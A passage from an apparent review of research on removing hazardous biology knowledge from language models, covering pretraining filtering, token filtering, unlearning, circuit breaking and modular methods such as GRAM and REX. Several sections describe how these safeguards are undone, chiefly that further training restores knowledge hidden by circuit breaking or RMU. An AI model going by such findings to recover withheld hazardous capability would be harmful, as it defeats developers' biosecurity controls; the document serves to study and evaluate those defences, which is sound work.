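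However, circuit breaking trains a model to scramble its own processing when the text concerns the target subject. It may therefore be more accurate to say that the model keeps a single reading skill that stops working on certain topics. The difference hardly matters to someone who wants help with a hazardous paper, as long as the skill stays blocked on those topics. It matters more for the shared-mechanism claim, which could be true of such a model even if the model is useless for the hazardous project.

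The range of topics that sets off the fault also matters. LAMBADA passages are not about biology, and MMLU-HSC-Bio tests recall without a passage to read. *Deep Ignorance* reports no open-book test on harmless biology, so it is unknown whether these models could still use an abstract about yeast genetics or bird diets. RMU did much of its damage in subjects close to its target, and circuit breaking could easily do the same. If the models failed on yeast papers too, they would have lost the ability to read biology in general, and the objection would hold for a skill that biologists need.

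Further training, even on Wikipedia text, quickly restored the knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed. Filtering was much more durable. The same Wikipedia training left the filtered models' hazard scores unchanged, and even after training on 300 million tokens of hazard-related papers, they scored below the unfiltered model. This is good evidence that the filtered models had never learned the facts, whereas circuit breaking had only hidden facts the models had learned.

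### Precise facts and broad habits

Filtering has worked less well against other kinds of harm. Maini and colleagues filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data of a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found that the filtered model was sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour than an unfiltered one. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on Maini's models and similarly found that the filtered versions were not consistently harder to misuse, and were considerably easier to misuse in one kind of test.

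*Deep Ignorance* offers an explanation, which it presents as speculation. It distinguishes knowledge, such as scientific and engineering facts, from propensities, such as a toxic tone or a willingness to comply with harmful requests. Knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small subset of its training documents. A propensity requires no precise information, so a model can pick it up from almost anywhere. Filtering should therefore work on knowledge and largely fail on propensities. Rosser and Lee's results on formatting habits fit this explanation.

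Debugging skill does not fit neatly on either side. The hypothesis relies on two properties, how precise a piece of knowledge is and how many documents teach it, and in laboratory work these do not always go together. The table applies both to harmless examples.

| What the model learns | Precise? | Where it comes from | Likely effect of filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uric acid in bird droppings blocks PCR | Yes | A few papers | Removes it |
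| Too little PCR product: lower the temperature at which primers attach | Yes | A great many protocols | Small, unless the filter removes most of molecular biology |
| Change one thing at a time | No | Troubleshooting advice on every subject | None |
| A rude tone | No | Much of the web | Small |

For this purpose, the logic of debugging behaves like a propensity, while the rare facts that some diagnoses depend on behave like knowledge. Most everyday laboratory skill falls in between and consists of rules like the one about primers.

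If that is right, filtering would make a model worse at debugging a hazardous experiment only when the fault depends on a rare fact. How often that happens is unknown. Testing the *Deep Ignorance* models could not have settled this, because they were not trained to follow instructions and, as EleutherAI warns, often fall into repetition, so they could hardly have written out a diagnosis. Someone would need to filter a model capable of real laboratory help and then test it on ordinary and hazard-related faults, as the MBCT and HPCT do.

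### Small models and second thoughts

These models were weak even for their size. The unfiltered model scored 43% on the harder version of WMDP biology with the options shown, while Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger open model from 2024, scored 65%. The team stopped general training once the models passed 50% on the full biology test and spent the rest of its computing budget on filtered versions. A model that scores 45% on MMLU has little reasoning ability to make up for missing facts, and readers objected that a more capable model might deduce those facts.

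Multiple-choice tests are also a limitation. O'Brien's team rewrote the hazard-related papers to be full of errors and trained filtered models on them, expecting the models to do even worse on WMDP, but their scores often rose. The team suspects that the biological vocabulary made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. If false papers can raise a score, part of the score measures familiarity with the field's language, and part of the drop after filtering may be a loss of that familiarity.

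Repeating the study with a frontier model would also require a harder test. *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* found that several models already matched or exceeded experts on WMDP's biology questions. Scores on those questions and on MMLU's biology questions had levelled off well below 100%, which suggests that the questions models still miss contain errors. Filtering might remove knowledge from a frontier model without either test detecting the loss.

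By autumn 2026, O'Brien had become much more pessimistic about filtering as a safeguard for open-weight models. O'Brien wrote that aggressive filtering might work for a while but would stop working as models became more capable, because users can retrain an open model or give it the missing information to read. O'Brien also worried that *Deep Ignorance* had presented filtering too favorably and should have put more emphasis on how it fails.

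O'Brien changed position partly because of experience with newer models. In 2025, O'Brien thought a model that needed a search tool would add little, because a person could run the same search. A year later O'Brien, who could already program, was getting enormous help from AI agents that ran experiments around the clock. Much of that help came from the agents' general skill in applying information that O'Brien already had or could easily get. If hazardous projects work the same way, removing facts will achieve less each year, even if it still does little harm to science.

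This is a judgement about safety, and O'Brien did not withdraw the finding that filtering can remove hazard-related facts while leaving general ability almost intact. O'Brien now argues that a robust safeguard for open models would have to stop them both from learning the target knowledge and from reasoning about it when someone supplies it. Circuit breaking briefly stopped a small model from reasoning about supplied knowledge, but no method in *Deep Ignorance* still did so after further training on hazard-related papers.

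## Removing medicine while keeping biology

A filter aimed at weapons-related text will also delete some ordinary science, and the subjects closest to the target are most at risk. *Deep Ignorance* measured this loss only partially, because its test of harmless biology left out virology and medical genetics. Two other experiments varied how strict the filter was and measured the effect on neighbouring subjects. One removed text about weapons, and the other removed medicine while trying to keep biology. An advantage of removing medicine is that researchers can safely test and publish exactly what the model has lost.

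### Anthropic's filter for weapons-related text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic filtered text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The team trained models in pairs, using the same number of documents for each model. One model in each pair learned from unfiltered data, and the other learned only from documents that a small classifier rated as harmless. The team used WMDP questions to measure hazardous knowledge and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions to measure knowledge of the nearest harmless science. They also tested the models on mathematics, code, prose and MMLU as a whole.

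At the threshold they settled on, accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. With chance at 25%, the score above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8:

ratio = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model lost a third of its measurable hazardous knowledge, and none of the harmless scores fell significantly. Each accuracy has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true loss could plausibly be between a quarter and two fifths. Even the unfiltered model had little measurable hazardous knowledge. By comparison, Zephyr-7B scored nearly 39 points above chance on WMDP biology before unlearning.

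When Chen and colleagues made the filter stricter, performance fell mainly in chemistry and biology. Prose and code did not get worse, and mathematics improved at some thresholds and declined at others. A filter that damaged general reasoning should have hurt code and mathematics too. The pattern looks more like the result of a classifier deleting ordinary chemistry and biology material by mistake. This is a problem for scientists, but it could shrink as classifiers improve.

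Better classifiers may be hard to build, though. In a test on artificial examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, was the best of Anthropic's classifiers at telling harmful documents from harmless ones. Yet when Chen and colleagues used it to check the small classifier's choices, the resulting models scored slightly higher on hazardous questions than models trained on unfiltered data. The team suspects that real documents differ from the artificial ones, and that a written definition of harm misses distinctions that a classifier can learn from examples.

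This filter covered chemical weapons, whereas Li and colleagues had left chemistry alone because they feared the damage. But Chen and colleagues combine chemistry and biology into one score, so their experiment can't show whether chemistry is harder to separate. They also leave open how well any filter can work on general scientific ability, which helps both malicious and legitimate users.

### Medicine as a stand-in

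In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) studied how the effect of filtering changes with model size. They could not afford to train models capable enough to show dangerous skills, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to remove it while keeping the neighbouring field of biology. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages, with and without the medical text.

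The result depends on how the researchers defined medicine. Their definition followed the topics in medical exams and included symptoms, treatments, drugs, human physiology, immunology, virology and medical genetics. They kept animal behaviour, public health, and biochemistry and genetics without a medical purpose.

Most filters accept or reject whole documents. Suppose an ecologist's long web page about the diet of swallows includes one sentence on treating an insect bite. A document filter must either delete the whole page or let the medical sentence through. Such mixtures are common in the training set, where only about 23% of documents contained no medical tokens. The document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

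Token filtering removes only the medical words. This requires a label for every token, which Rathi and Radford got from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal signals into features that can each be described in words. They picked out about 600 medical features, marked the tokens that strongly activated at least two of them, and extended the marks to neighbouring words to catch whole phrases. They then trained a small classifier to predict these labels. It uses the words on both sides of each token, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Its predictions still differed from the labels on about 11% of tokens.

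They tried two ways of using the labels. *Loss masking* skips the weight update whenever the token to be predicted is medical. The model still reads the sentence about the insect bite and can use it to predict later words, but it is never trained to produce the medical words. *Token removal* also replaces those words with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Masking keeps the passage readable, but the model may learn some of what the medical words mean from the text around them. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

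### What a compute slowdown measures

The most striking figure in the paper is a *compute slowdown* of more than 7,000 for token removal in the largest model, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. As compute rises, the model's error in predicting text falls along a fairly regular curve, and Rathi and Radford used the curve to express lost knowledge as wasted training:

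1. Train a model on filtered text and measure its prediction error on medical articles.
2. Train several unfiltered models of different sizes and plot their error against their compute.
3. Use that plot to find how much compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same error as the filtered one.
4. Divide the filtered model's compute by that amount.

A slowdown of 7,000 means that the filtered model predicted medical articles only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. It does not mean that the filtered model knew 7,000 times less medicine. Prediction error falls slowly as compute grows, so a moderate difference in error corresponds to an enormous difference in compute. If error were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 (an invented figure), cutting compute 30-fold would raise the error by about 19%, and cutting it 7,000-fold would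 raise it by about 56%. Token removal would still be much more effective, but it would add only about three times as much error, even though its slowdown is more than 200 times as large.

The 7,000 figure is also an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford gave each model an amount of text roughly proportional to its size, so compute grew with about the square of the number of parameters, and their smallest model used around 1/900 of the compute of their largest. An unfiltered model with 1/7,000 of the compute would be smaller than any in the series, so the figure must rely on extending the curve. It is safer to read it as "very large" than as a measurement.

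The slowdown grew with model size under both kinds of filter, and this trend is more informative than the exact number. If larger models were getting better at reconstructing the missing medicine from the biology and general text left in their training data, the slowdown should have shrunk. This is some evidence against the reconstruction claim, though a model with 1.8 billion parameters can hardly reason by current standards. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which could learn a subject from the few passages that slip through a filter or from material a user supplies.

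### Exam scores and fluent nonsense

Prediction error favours token filtering, because the method stops the model from practising the words on which the error is measured. Rathi and Radford therefore also trained their largest models to answer questions. The filtered models scored close to chance on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, which has questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam.

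They also had the models answer health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. Token filtering cut the rate of correct answers by a factor of at least 10 compared with the unfiltered model (the paper gives both 10 and 20). When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, one model answered that a cold is a lack of heat, usually below 10 °C. The model had evidently learned the everyday meaning of "cold" but not the medical one, and it gave a plausible answer based on the everyday meaning.

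The models also became three to four times less likely to write coherently about health, even though the judge had a low standard and only required an answer to read like normal English. They wrote almost as well as before when given ordinary instructions about other subjects. Writing fluently about a subject therefore seems to require practice with its vocabulary, and a filter can remove that practice for a single field. Losing fluency goes a little beyond losing facts, but fluency is very different from the skill of working out why an experiment failed.

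### The cost to biology

To find out how the cost rises with the strength of the filter, Rathi and Radford trained models of 521 million parameters on text from which they had removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They measured prediction error on medical articles and on bioRxiv papers, which are biology manuscripts that researchers share before publication. They plot the results as curves and print no values, but the pattern is clear:

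| Comparison | Medicine | Biology and other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter filter, same model size | Larger loss | Larger loss |
| Token filter instead of document filter, set to remove equal medical skill | Same loss | Smaller loss in biology |
| Strict filter, larger model | Gap to the unfiltered model widens | More of the lost skill returns |

As the last row reflects, a strict filter deletes nearly all the medical text but only part of the biology, and a larger model can learn a good deal of biology from what remains. A developer can therefore offset some of the harm to neighbouring science by spending more on training. At any fixed size, though, stricter filters made models worse at everything Rathi and Radford measured.

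Only the largest models were tested on multiple-choice questions. Token filtering lowered their biology scores slightly and had no effect on other sciences or the humanities. Document filtering did about as well on those subjects but left more medical knowledge in place. The paper's main text describes no noticeable damage to the subjects the models were meant to keep, but the chart's caption acknowledges the small loss in biology, which makes it the better guide to the effect on science. As with Li and colleagues' unlearning and Anthropic's filter, the unintended damage was in a subject closely related to the one being removed.

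Filtering also made topics within the removed field harder to distinguish. Simple classifiers applied to the models' internal signals could still separate medical text from other text, but in small models trained with token filtering, they did poorly at separating neurology from infectious disease. A developer would struggle to make such a model discuss one branch of a removed field and refuse another, because the model would have learned too little to distinguish them. Like Li and colleagues, Rathi and Radford suggest a complete version for trusted users, which a developer could make by training the filtered model on the missing text. A developer could also offer two versions by keeping the sensitive knowledge in a removable part of the model.

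### Is medicine a fair stand-in?

In some ways, medicine is easier to remove than hazardous biology. It is a huge field with its own vocabulary, and most medical text is easy to recognize. Hazardous biology is a small part of biology, and closely related research uses the same organisms, equipment and terms. A classifier that separates clinical text from ecology with 89% accuracy might do much worse at separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology.

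Rathi and Radford's definitions also made biology easier to preserve. They counted virology, immunology and medical genetics as medicine, so the models lost these subjects by design. The small drop in biology scores is therefore somewhat reassuring for a biologist who works on plant genetics, but not for a virologist.

The larger difficulty is that these exams mostly test medical knowledge. Thapa, Wu and colleagues, in *Reasoning or Knowledge*, used a classifier to sort the questions in 11 biomedical benchmarks and found that only 32.8% needed multi-step reasoning. They describe both MedQA and MedMCQA as mixing such questions with ones a model can answer from memory. Near-chance scores on these two tests are good evidence that filtering can remove knowledge, but the inseparability objection is mainly about skill.

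Medicine does involve a skill much like debugging. A doctor who meets an unexplained fever lists possible causes, orders a test that distinguishes between them and revises the list, as the ecologist did when a PCR gave no band. But the exam scores can't show whether the filtered models lost that skill, because a model that reasoned well about causes would still fail if its training data didn't cover the diseases.

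Neither experiment tested experimental debugging. The bioRxiv papers contain methods sections, so a model that predicts them well has learned something about how laboratories work. But predicting the next word of a method is much easier than finding a mistake in it. A proper test would give filtered and unfiltered models the same faulty yeast experiment, then a medical problem with the same logical structure and all the necessary facts supplied. If the filtered model solved the first problem but failed the second, it would have lost a skill specific to medicine. Solving both would show that filtering had removed only facts. However, models of this size are not capable enough for such a test. Even without filtering, Rathi and Radford's smaller models were too weak to give useful scores on the medical exams.

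General troubleshooting advice should also survive this filter, because the classifier selects words by topic. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that an ideal filter would remove the text that most improves an unwanted ability, whatever its subject, and that some of this text may pass their filter because nothing in it looks medical.

### Filtering viruses out of protein models

Protein language models, by contrast, can't read papers or reason in words. A protein is a chain of amino acids, written as a string of letters, and these models learn to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. If a model trained without viral proteins has any skill with them, that skill must come from patterns they share with other proteins.

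*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., October 2026) reports training protein language models at five sizes, with and without viral proteins. Viral sequences made up only 0.9% of the data. The table shows how removing them affected two tests on viral proteins. The first measures the model's error in predicting hidden amino acids. The second measures how well the model's ranking of mutations by their effect on a protein agrees with laboratory measurements, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning none.

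| Parameters | Rise in prediction error | Change in mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 |

Filtering changed neither measure by as much as 0.01 on non-viral proteins at any model size. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, the filtered models' mutation scores improved 99% as much as the unfiltered models' on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, too, general skill grew normally while skill in the removed domain lagged behind.

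But the effect was uneven. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three quarters of the rise in prediction error in the largest model, and mutation scores for some other families hardly changed. The unfiltered models had been best at retroviruses, so the filter had more skill to remove there. Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, which makes comparisons between model sizes less certain.

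They then tested whether training on related data would restore the ability. They took a 3-billion-parameter model whose training data had been filtered more widely, to also remove close non-viral relatives of viral proteins, and trained it further on mutation measurements from non-viral proteins alone. Its score on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's original score. On a second set of viral tests, the same training closed 33% of the gap.

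Those percentages overstate how much specifically viral skill came back, because the extra training taught the task in general. The unfiltered model also improved when given the same training, and the gap between the two models shrank only from 0.116 to 0.091. That is about a fifth, and the gap on the second set of tests shrank by a similar proportion. Training on the removed viral sequences themselves, by contrast, restored almost all of the lost performance.

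Earlier work on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, was less encouraging. Wei, Siegel and Henderson report in *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* that data on related viruses quickly restored an ability the developers had filtered out, and that the model had kept some of the information despite the filtering. These data may have helped more than Maiwald and colleagues' measurements did because those measurements were non-viral.

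The protein results also give a rough estimate of how much of the skill is specific to the domain. Before any extra training, the filtered model scored 0.141 on viral mutations and the unfiltered one about 0.257. Patterns common to other proteins therefore accounted for roughly 55% of the unfiltered score, and the other 45% depended on data on the viral proteins and their close relatives.

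## GRAM: putting virology in a removable part of the model

Filtering a field out of the training data stops the whole model from learning it, so a developer who wants one version that knows virology and another that doesn't has to train two models. This is very expensive at the largest sizes. Two recent methods keep the virology text but control which weights learn from it, so the developer can delete those weights later. The versions with and without virology share all their other weights, so any difference between them must come from the deleted ones.

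### A compartment for biology

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier method, selective gradient masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to confine what it learned about biology, which made up 3.7% of the text, to a small compartment. For this compartment, they reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer and one of the 32 attention heads, which relate words to one another.

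After each batch of text, training calculates a gradient, which is the direction in which to change each weight to reduce the prediction error. For biology articles, the team set the gradient to zero everywhere outside the compartment, so the whole model predicted the text but only the compartment learned from it. For a tenth of the other articles, they switched the compartment off so that the rest of the model would learn to work without it. They trained on the remaining articles in the usual way. After training, they set every weight in the compartment to zero.

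The table compares the result with two filters. Each figure is the share of an ordinary model's training compute needed to reach the same prediction error, so 100% means no loss.

| | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |
| Filter for biology only | about 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Filter for biology and its neighbours | about 5% | 33% | 115% |

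The filtered models score above 100% on general subjects because they used the same compute to train on less varied text, and so trained on more of it. Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and did much less damage to the neighbouring sciences than the broad filter, though those sciences still lost more than a third of their effective compute.

But this model was already poor at biology before the deletion, matching an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Shilov and colleagues also tried a version with a compartment four times as wide, in which some of the shared weights could learn from biology articles too. In biology, this version matched an ordinary model trained with 70% of the compute before deletion and 12% afterwards. This partly supports the objection, because the model seems to have needed shared weights to learn biology well, although the wider compartment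 may explain part of the improvement. Even so, deleting the compartment removed most of what the model had gained.

### How GRAM works

AE Studio, a technology company, worked with Anthropic on a version for several fields at once, called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe the method, which works like this:

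1. Start with an untrained model and add a small group of extra neurons, called a module, to every layer for each field.
2. When the text is general, let the general weights predict it and learn from it. Now and then, switch on one module at random, so that the model gets used to working with or without it.
3. When the text is about virology, let the general weights and the virology module predict it together. Always update the module, but update the general weights only some of the time.
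4. After training, keep the virology module or delete it.

With one field, the output of a layer is

output = G(x) + m · V(x)

where x is the input, G is the general part of the layer, V is the virology module, and m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose that for some word G contributes 2.0 to one of the layer's outputs and V adds 0.5. Later layers receive 2.5 with the module and 2.0 without it.

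Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a strict form of the method that freezes the general weights whenever the text is about virology. In the main experiment, however, about half of the virology batches updated the general weights, so deleting the module could not remove everything the model had learned from those batches.

The design assumes that some of what a model needs in a domain is specific to that domain. Training only corrects errors, and the general weights can already predict the grammar of a virology paper and much of its reasoning, so the module mostly has to learn what those weights get wrong. A module for bird droppings should hold the fact about uric acid, while the general practice of checking controls stays in the general weights. In terms of the product formula, the module holds as much of the specific knowledge as possible, and deleting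 it leaves general skill unchanged.

The model is trained on general text with the modules off, which partly explains why it still performs well on general text after the deletion. The drop in its performance on the deleted field is more informative. If general skill were enough for virology, deleting the module would make little difference.

### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance by how well a model predicts text, and they convert the prediction error into a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model of the same size on all the data and record its error on each field as training proceeds. Then

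compute ratio = (training steps the ordinary model needs to reach the tested model's error) / (training steps in the ordinary model's full run)

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 20,000 steps, and its error on virology papers is 3.2 halfway through and 3.0 at the end. If a model without its virology module has an error of 3.2, its compute ratio is 10,000 / 20,000 = 0.5. A ratio of 1 would mean its error was the same as the ordinary model's at the end of training.

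The ratio is roughly the inverse of Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown, so a ratio of 0.5 corresponds to a slowdown of about 2. Both measures make a modest difference in error look large. In this invented example, the error is only about 7% higher.

### Stories without aliens

An experiment with children's stories illustrates what deleting a module removes. Roland and colleagues trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million short stories covering 48 topics, and gave four of the topics, including aliens, their own modules. One test story begins with a boy called Samuel who wakes before dawn to a whirring sound outside. With the alien module on, the model continued with a small, glowing alien in the yard. With the module deleted, it still told a story, but about tiny robots working in the fields.

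Some topics were much easier to remove than others. With all four modules deleted, the compute ratio was 0.61 for stories about deadlines and 0.90 for stories about bygone eras. Apparently, a model can learn most of what it needs for stories set in the past from other stories.

The team also varied how often the general weights could learn from stories on the four topics. When they never did, the ratios were 0.90 for general stories, 0.88 for topics whose module was on and 0.69 for deleted topics. When they always did, the ratios rose to 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Text on a special topic evidently teaches some general skill as well, so confining what the model learns from it lowers performance outside the deleted topics, a mild form of what the objection predicts. Over most of the range, though, the developer could accept a small loss in general performance in exchange for a much larger loss on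 the deleted topics.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text from educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens (about 0.25% of the data) on each of four fields: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code.

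The table gives compute ratios averaged over five configurations, one with no special field and four with one field each. The last column gives the ratios after the team retrained each model on about half a million tokens from each removed field to see whether the ability came back.

| | General text | Field kept | Fields removed | Removed fields after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering (five separate models) | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
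| GRAM (one model) | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Filtered model with add-ons | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Deleting GRAM's modules removed the capability almost as well as never training on the text, and retraining did not restore most of what was lost. The unlearning method, MaxEnt, looked best before retraining, but retraining undid nearly all of its effect.

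The model with add-ons is the best evidence in this experiment that a residue exists. The team trained the base model on general text alone, froze its weights and trained a small add-on for each field. The frozen weights never learned from the virology papers, yet with the virology add-on the model reached 0.95 on virology. At least for predicting text, the general skill needed for virology papers can come almost entirely from other subjects.

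The scores behind the average for removed fields vary widely. With only the virology module on, GRAM scored 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. The published averages imply about 0.69 for virology when its own module is off. General text, including other programming languages, helped the model very little in predicting Lisp. But it was enough for the model to predict cybersecurity papers as well as the ordinary model could three quarters of the way through its training. By this measure, the residue is large for Lisp and fairly small for cybersecurity and virology.

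There are two reasons to think the virology figure understates the residue. First, most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which the model can predict without knowing any virology. When Roland and colleagues looked at individual words in a few sample sentences, the extra error fell mainly on specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral", and hardly at all on grammar words. Second, they labelled whole datasets rather than individual pages, so an educational web page about viruses counted as general text. Deleting the module therefore removed much of what the model had learned from virology papers, but not what it had learned about viruses from the web.

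GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when labels were missing. The team hid half of the labels and treated unlabelled text as general when filtering. The filtered model then scored 0.85 on the removed fields, while GRAM, which trained on unlabelled text with every module on, scored 0.60. This matters to developers because labels are never complete in practice.

In an earlier experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues found that unlabelled Spanish text mostly changed the weights reserved for Spanish, even though training could change any of the weights. The model had trained on 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, but after they deleted the reserved weights, it retained no more Spanish than an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens. So once some weights specialise in a subject, later text on that subject tends to change the same weights.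 This is hard to reconcile with a strict shared-mechanism claim, although two languages are much easier to tell apart than virology and the rest of biology.

### Larger models lose more and still know more

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, increasing the amount of text in line with the number of parameters. The table shows results for five of these sizes, with the virology module on and the other three modules deleted.

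| Parameters | General text (tokens) | Ratio on general text | Ratio on removed fields | Removed fields after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 0.92 | 0.70 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 0.94 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

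Filtering gave almost the same figures. Larger models lost a larger share of what they would otherwise have learned about the removed field, while their general performance stayed close to normal. As with Rathi and Radford's medical filter, this trend is some evidence against the reconstruction claim, but these models are also far too small to reason like current ones, and the team trained only one model at each of the two largest sizes. In a summary, Roland and colleagues describe virology as the field that fell behind, but these runs kept virology and removed Lisp, cybersecurity and nuclear physics.

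According to the same summary, however, larger models are still better at the removed fields in absolute terms. In the table, the 5-billion-parameter model's performance on removed fields matched that of an ordinary model of the same size that had completed 42% of its training, or about 42 billion tokens. The 50-million-parameter model matched an ordinary model of its size at 70% of training, or less than 0.7 billion tokens. The larger model's performance therefore corresponded to roughly 6,000 times as much training compute, even though it had lost the equivalent of a larger share of its training.

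The objection predicts this. If a harmful project relies on general skill, a better model will help more with it even after a developer has deleted the specific knowledge. But the product formula predicts it too. Suppose a small model has general skill of 0.5 and a large one 0.9, and that specific knowledge is 0.4 in the small model and 0.8 in the large one. If deletion cuts specific knowledge to 0.1 in both, the results are:

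| | Success before deletion | Success after deletion | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.20 | 0.05 | 25% |
| Large model | 0.72 | 0.09 | 12.5% |

The share that remains falls by half while the absolute level nearly doubles. The falling share is evidence that the field-specific part is separable, but deleting a module may not keep a model below a fixed level of danger, because gains in general skill could carry it past that level. The experiments can't show how close any model is to such a level, since nobody has worked out how a model's error in predicting nuclear physics papers translates into help with a real project. Roland and colleagues argue that removal would remain useful even if models could re-derive what they had lost.

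### Moving knowledge in a finished model

GRAM requires training a model from scratch, and its developers tested it only on predicting text. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tried a related method, REX, on three finished open-weight models and tested them with questions. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small blocks ("experts") and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

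In every layer, the team copied the eight experts that hazard-related text activated most relative to general text. They then trained the model so that hazard-related text updated only the copies and general text bypassed them. Finally, they deleted the copies and applied a light version of RMU, the unlearning method from the WMDP paper, to the remaining model. The table gives percentage accuracy on WMDP biology.

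| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| Copied experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| RMU applied as well | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| After further ordinary training | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |

Deleting the experts removed only part of the knowledge, and RMU suppressed most of the rest. Further training on general instructions that excluded the life sciences then restored much of what RMU had suppressed. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, accuracy returned almost exactly to its pre-RMU level, which suggests that RMU had only hidden the knowledge and that any actual removal came from deleting the experts. About a third of the original above-chance accuracy stayed lost in those two models, and somewhat more in Gemma 4.

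Jin and colleagues emphasise a better result, which the developer gets by putting the experts back during the further training and deleting them afterwards. Accuracy then ends at 42.8% in Qwen3.5, 55.0% in Intern-S2 and 41.3% in Gemma 4. This helps a developer who trains a model before releasing it, but someone who retrains the released model doesn't have the experts to put back. Separating knowledge already spread through a model's weights seems considerably harder than keeping it separate from the start.

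General ability held up well. Removing the copied experts from the finished Qwen3.5 model lowered its MMLU score from 80.1% to 77.2% and its school mathematics score only from 83.4% to 83.3%. Both scores had already dropped by a little over two points during the earlier steps.

### The cost to ordinary biology

Most of the damage from REX was in biology and health, which scientists need. These subjects make up 15% of MMLU questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the total drop. In Intern-S2, accuracy on them was 68.2%, compared with 85.8% when the team applied RMU without moving any knowledge first. On all other subjects, the two versions were only a point apart. In these models, general reasoning looks separable from hazardous biology, but ordinary biology looks much less separable from it.

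Roland and colleagues' general text includes scientific papers, but they report no separate score for GRAM on biology outside virology. Performance in immunology or genetics could therefore have dropped substantially despite the ratio of 0.96 on general text. The Wikipedia experiment found a clear loss in neighbouring sciences.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge the problem on their project page, where they ask whether general knowledge of biology might be too closely related to virology for anyone to separate the two cleanly, in which case filtering would fail as well. Anthropic also concedes that some dual-use capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Like the decision to leave chemistry out of the WMDP unlearning experiment, this is an informed judgement, not a finding. The range from 0.07 for Lisp to 0.76 for cybersecurity suggests that the answer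 will differ by field.

No one has tested GRAM on scientific tasks such as finding the fault in a protocol. It would suit such a test unusually well, because a researcher could give the same model an ordinary troubleshooting problem with the virology module on and then off. The test would require a larger model that can follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't yet know whether the separation would survive instruction training. REX's results are mildly encouraging, since its experts still held much of the hazard-related knowledge after instruction training. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and says it may never do so.

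## BioTIER: defining the small part to withhold

Someone has to decide what counts as hazardous knowledge before a developer can filter, unlearn or compartmentalise it. Most experiments so far have used a rough rule, such as the *Deep Ignorance* keyword list, so some of the damage to models' ability in ordinary science may come from the rule itself.

Defenders of removal argue that a careful rule would withhold very little. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026) make this case on behalf of SecureBio in *BioTIER*. They argue that biomedical research fills tens of millions of published articles, and only a tiny fraction of that knowledge concerns matters such as obtaining dangerous pathogens, evading biosecurity measures or engineering an organism that could cause a pandemic. If a developer withheld only that fraction, a model could still help scientists with everything else.

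### Three sets of prompts

The BioTIER benchmark tries to define the small fraction to withhold. Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts by hand, and every prompt passed three rounds of review.

| Set | Prompts | Coverage | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
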